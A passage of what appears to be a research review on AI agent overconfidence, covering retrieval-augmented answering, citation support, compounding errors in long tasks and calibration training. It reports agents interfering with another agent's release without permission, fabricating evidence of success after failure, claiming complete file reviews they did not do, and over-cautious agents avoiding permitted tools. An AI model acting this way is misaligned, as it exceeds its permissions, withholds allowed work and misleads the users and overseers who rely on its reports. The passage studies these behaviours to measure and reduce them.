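| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 20 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 3 | 48 |

The tool was always available, so the agents could interfere in every condition. The training, permissions and task also stayed the same, so the difference came from how the action was presented. A developer who lists every technically possible action could make an agent overstep more without changing the model.

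Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs of a scenario in which older models interfered about nine times in ten. Training can evidently produce restraint under strong temptation, perhaps through examples of agents that follow the rules, though the experiment can't show which change was responsible. The newer models mostly explained their refusals by the harm to the other agent, rather than by their lack of permission to touch the other release. These results don't show how they would treat an unauthorised action that harms nobody, like deleting Emily's promotional emails.

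## Retrieved documents and unearned confidence

An assistant that searches for documents before answering is usually more accurate than one that relies on memory, but it can become surer of its wrong answers and less willing to say that it doesn't know. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 88% to 95% on one set of questions after it learned to use a search tool. Research on retrieval also shows that people who vote on search-based answers favour citations almost as much when the cited page is irrelevant as when it supports the claim, but it doesn't show that preference data cause this overconfidence.

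### From query to citation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system turns the user's question into a query, searches a collection of documents, and puts the best matches into the model's prompt. The model then reads them and writes an answer, often with citations. The search ranks documents by how well they match the query, so one ranks first even if none contains the answer.

Suppose a user asks an AI system when the supplier received the March payment. The system can search the company's files but not its bank account. It retrieves an invoice due on 4 March, an email confirming that February's payment arrived, and the supplier's payment terms. The table shows what two invented systems do next.

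| Step | System that must answer | System that may say "not found" |
|---|---|---|
| Query and search | Finds three pages that match some of the words | Finds the same three pages |
| Selection | Passes them on without their match scores | Passes them on, marked as weak matches |
| Reading | Looks for the likeliest date | Looks for a statement that the payment arrived |
| Answer | "The supplier received it on 4 March." | "The invoice was due on 4 March, but I found no record of the payment arriving." |
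| Citation | Cites the invoice for the date of receipt | Cites the invoice for the due date only |

The first system loses track of the uncertainty in three steps. It drops the weak match score when it selects the invoice, misreads the due date as the date of receipt, and then cites the invoice, which makes the answer look checked. The invoice is real, concerns the right supplier and shows the date given in the answer, so a user who only glances at it may take it as confirmation.

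### When the documents don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise test for the reading step. Retrieved text is sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. The three pages about the supplier are therefore insufficient. An email falsely stating that the payment had arrived would be sufficient, because the answer doesn't have to be true.

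The researchers used this test to sort questions from three datasets, then compared models' answers with and without retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Some of this fall is intended, since the retrieved documents often supply the answer. But when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required combining several facts.

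The models also correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient text. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the text supplied one missing fact and the rest came from the model's training. A rule that made a system abstain whenever its documents were insufficient would prevent these correct answers.

Joren and colleagues instead combined the model's own confidence with a smaller model's assessment of whether the text was sufficient. A simple statistical model used both signals to predict errors, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, though it made no difference for Gemma on the hardest dataset. Fine-tuning models on examples that ended in "I don't know" worked less well, and the tuned models still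 gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Search tools and code tools

Xuan and colleagues asked whether all tools make a model overconfident. They distinguish evidence tools, such as web search, from verification tools, such as a code interpreter, which runs a program and returns its output or an error message. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with no tool, with instructions for using one in its prompt, and after reinforcement learning to use one. The search questions came from Natural Questions (real Google searches) and HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several pages. The code tasks were maths problems, including problems from two years of the AIME, an American school competition.

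The researchers measured average confidence on questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups, so the comparison always covers the same questions.

| Questions | Tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool | Accuracy: no tool → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 15.5% → 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 18.7% → 27.4% |
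| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12.2% → 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 15.7% → 19.8% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63.4% → 77.0% |

Using search made the model more confident in wrong answers, while using code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that code often fails visibly, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model may then become more confident simply because it has searched, or because the results share words with the question, even if they don't support its answer.

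This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the task, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for maths. The contrast is also smaller than the word "dichotomy" suggests. With code, the trained model was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers, about as confident as it had been in wrong answers to factual questions with no tool.

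The three set-ups started from the same model, so its earlier preference training can't explain the differences between them. A prompt alone raised confidence on Natural Questions by about 2 points. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for matching the answer key and following the required format, added nearly 5 more. But reinforcement learning lowered confidence on the code tasks.

### Training a search agent to report its doubt

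To reduce the overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues developed Calibration Agentic RL (CAR). The agent must end each task with an answer and a confidence score, and the reward depends on both. One version uses the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and the outcome:

$$R = c - \lambda\,(q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of calibration. With $\lambda = 1$, any answer given with zero confidence earns 0, whether it is right or wrong. An agent can therefore avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. On Natural Questions, this version was very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.091, but its accuracy was only 22.3%, about half that of the ordinary search agent.

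The researchers' preferred reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If both weights are 1, a right answer earns between 1 and 2 points and a wrong one between −1 and 0. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected reward is highest when $q$ equals $p$.

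Suppose there is a 30% chance that the supplier received the payment on its due date, 4 March. Answering "4 March" with 30% confidence earns 0.39 points on average, while giving the same answer with 95% confidence loses 0.03. Replying "not found" would count as a wrong answer and earn 0 at best. The reward therefore trains an agent to report low confidence when it is guessing, but still favours guessing over replying "not found".

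The next table compares the ordinary search agent with one trained on this reward. The training did not include SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA.

| Model | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: ECE | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | SimpleQA Verified: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% → 45.5% | 0.528 → 0.303 | 34.8% → 36.6% | 0.610 → 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% → 69.3% | 0.363 → 0.238 | 40.7% → 40.9% | 0.441 → 0.150 |
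| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% → 45.5% | 0.452 → 0.272 | 42.2% → 41.8% | 0.287 → 0.106 |

The agents also became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, an ability that Leng and colleagues' corrected rewards had barely improved. For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, AUC rose from 0.600 to 0.699. Xuan and colleagues report that the improvement in calibration carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

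CAR also helped the code agent, whose ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024. A code interpreter evidently doesn't keep a small model well calibrated on problems that are too hard for it. All the models in the study had 3 to 7 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the results may not hold for the large models that write research reports.

### Irrelevant and contradictory pages

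In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which kinds of text inflate confidence. They gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. The models' average confidence rose both when the added passages were irrelevant and when they were on the right topic but didn't answer the question.

Passages that supported a different answer harmed calibration most. The models' confidence stayed about the same, but ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. In the payment example, this is like an agent finding one email that gives 4 March as the date the money arrived and another that gives 9 March, then reporting one date as firmly as if it had found only that email.

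Liu and colleagues then trained four small models on about 2,000 examples of the models' own reasoning. In each example, the model judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed, before giving an answer and a confidence score. They kept only examples in which the judgements were correct and the confidence fitted the outcome. Average ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.266 for Llama 3.1 8B, and by about 0.1 for each of the other three models.

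Training on the same answers and confidence scores without the judgements helped much less, and made two of the models worse than they were with an ordinary prompt. Learning to assess the passages therefore seems to matter more than learning to state lower numbers.

The training also teaches models to fall back on their own knowledge when the passages conflict or don't help. That makes sense for trivia, but a model has no knowledge of a private payment to fall back on. An agent in that position should report that it found nothing, or look elsewhere.

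### Citations that look like support

Deep research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked such reports from 14 models in three ways: whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. GPT-5.4's links always worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, but those pages supported only 47.7% of its cited claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on this third check, with 76.8%. The invoice in the payment example would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

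More searching made the problem worse. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance hardly changed.

These figures probably overstate the number of false claims. The AI judge failed claims that the page didn't mention, even true ones. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation wasn't meant to cover.

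Other tests give very different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Some failures involve no real source. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro that cited a dead link for a system that counts bus passengers from video. In other cases, the source exists but a later stage of the system misuses it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined multi-agent research systems and found that, in the two with stronger models, the main fault was citation errors by the coordinating agent rather than facts invented by the agents below it.

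Preference data could encourage such citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who compared two search-based answers to their own questions. Answers with more citations tended to win. In about 800 conversations, the researchers checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Voters' preferences were linked almost as strongly to irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as to supporting ones (0.285). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-unit lead in either kind of citation, on the study's normalised scale, gives an answer about a 57% chance of winning.

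A reward model trained on these votes might therefore reward irrelevant citations nearly as much as relevant ones. But the figures are correlations, and voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of both kinds. Miroyan and colleagues didn't train a model on the votes to see whether its citations became less relevant.

### Poor results, poor judgement or reluctance to abstain

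A system that answers without evidence may have had bad search results, misjudged them, or learned to avoid saying "I don't know". Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on all three in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state.

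Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered average abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2%.

Poor search results alone explain little of this. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a much noisier collection, six of the models abstained about as often (50.1% against 50.2%), though they used far more computation for each correct response. The apparent direction of the evidence mattered more. The models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant evidence pointed towards an answer, but on 89% to 99% when it all suggested that the question had no answer.

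The researchers didn't assign this evidence at random, so the questions in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty. But documents rarely record that something is unknown. A company's files may include confirmation that a payment arrived, but they seldom include a note that nobody knows whether it did.

Poor judgement of retrieved passages is a likely cause of overconfidence in small models, since Liu and colleagues improved calibration by teaching them to assess passages. It is a weaker explanation for larger models. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the text was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of Joren and colleagues' 115 difficult test cases when that was its only task. Yet when asked to answer questions, the same model often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so it seems not to have used this ability.

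There is also evidence that models are reluctant to abstain. In Xie and colleagues' tests, telling models that they could abstain raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2%, and adding examples raised it to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points. But the reluctance isn't fixed. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on all of Joren and colleagues' questions when it had no documents, so giving it documents must have changed its behaviour.

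None of these results shows that preference labels created the reluctance, and some reward models favour justified abstention. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models, including general chatbots used as judges. On questions that the retrieved text couldn't answer, the best reward models preferred the better response, such as an abstention over an invented answer, in 84.8% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 72.6% and GPT-4o mini in 51.8%. These pairs don't test whether a judge rejects needless abstention, so a judge that always favoured abstaining could score well.

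Preference data can also directly teach models to abstain when the retrieved passages lack the answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built pairs of responses to legal questions and labelled abstention as better in such cases. They trained Ministral-8B with DPO, then measured how often it scored the preferred response higher. Training on the original legal pairs raised this accuracy from 59.3% to 61.9%. Abstentions had often been shorter than the answers they were paired with, so the researchers rewrote the legal responses to make their lengths more similar. With this change and the addition of general pairs, accuracy reached 84.9%.

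Better labels can therefore teach a model to recognise when abstaining is right. But Franzone and colleagues tested the model only as a judge of other responses, so they can't say whether it would abstain more often when writing its own.

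## How unflagged errors build up over many steps

An agent has many chances to make a mistake in a long task, and an unnoticed mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong, an agent that never catches its errors has a 33% chance of leaving at least one in a 20-step task. An agent that flags and fixes four in five errors has an 8% chance. Agents are also poor at judging whether they have succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success for its code changes 73% of the time on average, when only 35% worked. However, none of the research on long tasks isolates preference training as the cause. Errors also don't compound at a fixed rate, since agents now complete much longer tasks than they did a year ago.

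### The compounding formula

Let $e$ be the chance that a step introduces an error, $c$ the share of errors that someone flags and fixes, and $n$ the number of steps. Each step leaves an error behind with probability $e(1-c)$. The chance that at least one error survives is therefore

$$P = 1-\big(1-e(1-c)\big)^n$$

With an error rate of 2% per step, this gives:

| Steps | No errors fixed (c = 0) | Half fixed (c = 0.5) | Four in five fixed (c = 0.8) |
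|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 18% | 8% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 33% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | 55% |

An agent that fixes four out of five errors has the same risk of leaving one unfixed over 100 steps as an agent that fixes none has over 20 steps.

If preference training discourages doubt, it would mainly lower $c$. The agent might make no more mistakes than before but flag fewer of them. A flag helps only if somebody acts on it. If an agent flags 80% of its errors and a quarter of those flags lead to a fix, $c$ is only 0.2, and the risk over 20 steps is 28%.

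The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error regardless of earlier steps, that any surviving error ruins the task, and that repairs always work and take no extra steps. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. For instance, some errors don't affect the outcome, and agents repair many others without a separate flag.

In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381 errors, including one critical error in each run that the failure traced back to. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331 errors. Another 22 went unrepaired but had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used. If the agents repaired none of the critical errors, they fixed 54% of all errors. That is a rough guide to $c$, but probably too low for agents in general, because every run in the sample failed.

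*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. An agent is therefore much more likely to make an error than to fail because of it.

### From a guess to a false report

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to mark all paid March invoices as settled, tell the suppliers, and report back. The database lists 40 March invoices, but three of the payments bounced.

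| Step | What the agent does | What a flag would achieve here |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Guesses that the field `payment_date` shows when money arrived. It actually shows when the payment was scheduled. | Reading the field's description would end the problem in one step. |
| 4 | Runs a query, which returns all 40 invoices without an error message. | Checking a few invoices against the bank record might expose the mistake. |
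| 5 | Writes "40 March invoices paid" in its notes. | "Assuming `payment_date` means arrival" would keep the doubt alive for later steps. |
| 6–14 | Marks the 40 invoices as settled. | Asking before the first change would avoid any damage. |
| 15–18 | Emails the suppliers to confirm payment. | The agent could correct the database, but not unsend the emails. |
| 19 | Checks its work by running the same query again, and gets 40. | A check against the bank record could still find the mistake. |
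| 20 | Reports that all 40 paid invoices are settled. | A warning would prompt the user to check, after three suppliers had received false news. |

The agent makes one mistake, at step 3. Its later steps are reasonable given that mistake, including the check at step 19, which repeats the original assumption. Flagging the assumption would be least disruptive at step 3, but doing so at any point until step 15 would still prevent all outside harm.

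A wrong guess is dangerous when it uses a field that exists, because the software may not return an error. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software and found that wrong field names produced error messages, while mistakes about how the business worked usually did not. In one case, the agent decided without any evidence that damaged LED boards belonged in a fridge, and wrote code that ran without errors. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right.

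Zhao and colleagues describe a real run with the same structure. At step 2, an agent running GPT-5 tried to move into a project folder. The command failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder. The problem first became visible at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work.

### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

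*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's chance of error stays constant from step to step, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt gave the model a list of words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, that chance fell below 50% within 15 turns.

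Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. The researchers judged each answer against the model's own previous total, so an old error carried forward did not count as a new one. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in those histories still affected them.

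Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes, and that reinforcement learning may weaken this tendency by rewarding success. If so, self-conditioning starts in pretraining, and preference labels are unlikely to be its source.

Newer models can still trust their earlier writing too much. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast real events, describes agents treating the reasons and lessons in their notes as settled facts, then making overconfident mistakes. But the agents did better with notes than without them, so deleting an agent's memory would be a poor remedy.

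Errors also cluster in realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs, most of which had a human-checked label for each step. In software engineering, agents went wrong on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For other computer tasks, mostly in a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

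Some of this clustering would appear even if no error caused another, because hard tasks and weak models produce many wrong steps in the same runs. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the histories, but only for simple addition.

For the same average error rate, clustering concentrates errors in fewer runs, so using the average in the formula overstates the chance that a run contains an error. If the two software-engineering rates held throughout, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. With that average and no repairs, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one error in 20 steps. The true chance is 46%, because an agent that has made no errors so far faces only the 3.0% rate.

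### Tracing failures to their source

Zhao and colleagues traced 1,184 failed runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks in a command-line terminal. An AI model drafted the labels and two people reviewed each run. The median run lasted 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the model had made the decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12. If any visible sign of trouble appeared, it typically came at about step 16.

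The most common cause, in 30.7% of the runs, was a false premise, meaning the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't checked. Overall, 57.9% of decisive errors came from ignoring or misusing available information, and 32.8% from a lack of knowledge or ability. An agent trained to sound sure might well skip checking its assumptions, but so might one trained only to finish tasks.

Agents responded to an error signal before the point of no return in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. Part of this difference arises because the first signal came too late in many failed runs. After the point of no return, most agents carried on, and 26% of all failed runs included fabricated evidence of success. Agents usually began fabricating evidence after the task was lost, so the fabrication concealed failures more often than it caused them.

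Agents can also overlook evidence in plain view. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that relied on the same false belief as the old one.

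That last result sounds worse than it is because the study sampled only failed runs. A run in which a flag led to a complete repair would probably have succeeded, so it wouldn't be in the sample. The study therefore shows that flags can fail, but not how often they work. Humans have not yet checked the study's labels.

Feedback from the environment can make up for an agent's lack of doubt. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the problem. In the other computer tasks, agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had little feedback to confirm a fix. Preference training that suppressed doubt would therefore do less damage where good tests exist than in the payment example, where no failing test would expose the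 mistake.

Qi and colleagues also annotated 486 failed runs of customer-service and coding tasks, and found that the critical error often came in the middle of the run or later. Agents in these tasks first gathered information and then made the decision that caused the run to fail. A check just before the first consequential action would suit such tasks better than one at the start.

Finding the source of an error afterwards is also hard. When Qi and colleagues gave seven recent models the full record of failed coding runs, which averaged 120 steps, the models identified the critical step in only 7% to 17% of the runs. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a language model missed the root cause 173 times, and in 47% of those cases it picked the step where the error became visible. A user who reads only the end of a log is likely to make the same mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 84.1% of failed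 software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

A specialised checker can do better. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find wrong steps and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2% without retraining the agent.

Some false reports come from the software around the agents rather than from an agent. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs in one dataset, a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators blamed agents for these failures, and in most cases they blamed the wrong agent.

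### Errors passed between agents

When agents work in teams, one agent's unflagged error becomes another's input. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in teams of agents and tracked which agents repeated or relied on it. They fitted a model with two rates, where $\beta$ is the chance in each round that an agent adopts the claim from any one teammate who holds it, and $\delta$ is the chance in each round that an agent drops it.

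| Arrangement of agents | β | δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one agent in the centre | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layers, each passing work to the next | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with links between neighbours | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh, with many direct links | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it. The low $\beta$ in the mesh gave little protection because each agent received the claim from several others. If $k$ other agents repeat the claim, an agent's chance of adopting it in one round is $1-(1-\beta)^k$. With four other agents and a $\beta$ of 0.37, that chance is 84%.

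Errors build up more when agents share a model, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), because agents with the same blind spots are less able to correct one another. It cites research by Barrak on a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. In *FutureSim*, agents that started from a weaker agent's forecasts stayed too close to them, even when they could have made better ones themselves.

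However, agents can revise or reject the errors they receive. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how far each agent in a team adopted, revised or rejected an error. They ran the same question with and without the error and compared each agent's input and output. Combining these measurements along the paths between agents let them predict how sensitive the whole team would be to an error. In a simple case where the first agent passes on 80% of an error and the second passes on half of what it receives, 40% reaches the final answer.

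Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that ignored the links between agents' responses. Giving retrieved documents to the agent the method picked out raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Some of that gain comes from retrieval itself. All the agents used Qwen models, so it is unclear how readily other models reject errors.

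In the team experiments, agents receive errors as ordinary statements. If the first agent in the payment example had written "I haven't confirmed what this field means", the next agent would at least have had a reason to check. None of these experiments measures how much such a warning would slow an error's spread.

### Why longer tasks are now possible

AI models now complete long tasks that would have remained almost impossible if the error rate were fixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

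Under the compounding formula, this means the chance of a fatal error per hour of work fell from 50% to about 2.5%. The comparison is rough, because METR's tasks changed over that time. We also can't tell from it whether models make fewer errors or repair more of them, since both lower $e(1-c)$.

Small improvements in accuracy have large effects on length. When agents fix no errors, Sinha and colleagues show that a model succeeds with probability $s$ on tasks of up to about

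$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

steps. For an even chance of success, an error rate of 2% allows 34 steps, 1% allows 69, and 0.1% allows 693. A model can therefore gain less and less accuracy per step and still handle tasks that keep getting longer.

An even chance of success is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 90% chance of completing a task that takes about four hours, and a 99% chance of completing one that takes about 23 minutes.

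The measurements are also uncertain for long tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and unstated knowledge. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent would notice a missing detail, such as what `payment_date` means.

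### Predicted and actual success

Agents could prevent some damage by recognising when their finished work is likely to be wrong. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether they can, using 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of substantial changes to real software. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance that the attempt had succeeded. The second agent could read the code but couldn't run it, so it had less evidence than a working agent with access to tests.

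The researchers asked for estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after the agent had produced a finished change. These are the averages:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
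| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The agents' confidence fell during the work about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38). An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned many runs that were going to succeed.

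Confidence rose again when the second agent reviewed a finished change. In one case, the agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing a plausible change, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the change failed. As with the guessed field name at step 3, the original doubt was justified and the finished work hid it.

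Estimates made before the work were slightly better at separating successes from failures than those made after ordinary review. The AUC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after review for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped most. For a change to the OpenLibrary website that failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs estimated 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

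Across the three models, ordinary reviewers rated 72% of the failed changes at 70% or higher, and bug-hunting reviewers rated 45% that high. If a developer sent every change rated below 70% to a human, ordinary review would flag 28% of the failures and bug-hunting review would flag 55%, although bug-hunting costs about twice as much.

Lower estimates can improve calibration without making it easier to tell good work from bad, as with Leng and colleagues' corrected rewards. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates by 11 points on successful changes and 12 on failed ones, so it did almost nothing to help distinguish them. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates gave a far lower ECE (0.01 against 0.30). Estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 8 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.5. The larger drops on failures suggest that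 the prompt helped these two models judge their work better, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A method that uses an agent's whole trajectory had the same problem. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a small statistical model on 48 features of the agent's token probabilities at each step. On a very difficult set of exam questions, ECE fell from 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence to 0.031 for the trained model. AUC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so most of the gain came from lowering confidence overall. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explores another option, which is to train the agent's own confidence on whether its tasks eventually succeed.

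Bias towards their own work isn't the main reason the coding agents are overconfident. In a smaller test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own. Both were overconfident about their own changes and about each other's.

Other tests have since found overconfidence in newer models. In *FutureSim*, 27.4% of GPT 5.5's wrong final forecasts gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50%, compared with 3.7% for GLM 5.1. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) asked agents to predict their own scores on long, specialised tasks. On average, they overestimated their scores. More reasoning made almost no difference, just as it failed to stop agents from exceeding their authority.

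Final reports can mislead even when an agent doesn't say how confident it is. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) tested eight proprietary frontier models and four open ones on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

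These tests differ too much from Kaddour and colleagues' to show whether the gap between predicted and actual success on software tasks has narrowed. The gap could narrow because agents succeed more often, even if their judgement hasn't improved.

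## Training that rewards justified doubt, asking and restraint

If feedback that rewards confidence makes models overconfident, feedback that rewards justified doubt should make them less so. Several experiments support this. Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence to a right-or-wrong reward cut one model's calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training agents to prefer trajectories with no broken rules reduced the share of test runs in which they broke rules from 37% to 10%. These agents also stopped using some tools that the rules allowed, so such training can make agents too cautious. However, a remedy can work without removing the original cause, so these results don't prove that rewarding confidence made the models overconfident. Most of the experiments also changed automatic rewards rather than the preferences of human or AI judges.

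### Paying a model to report its doubt

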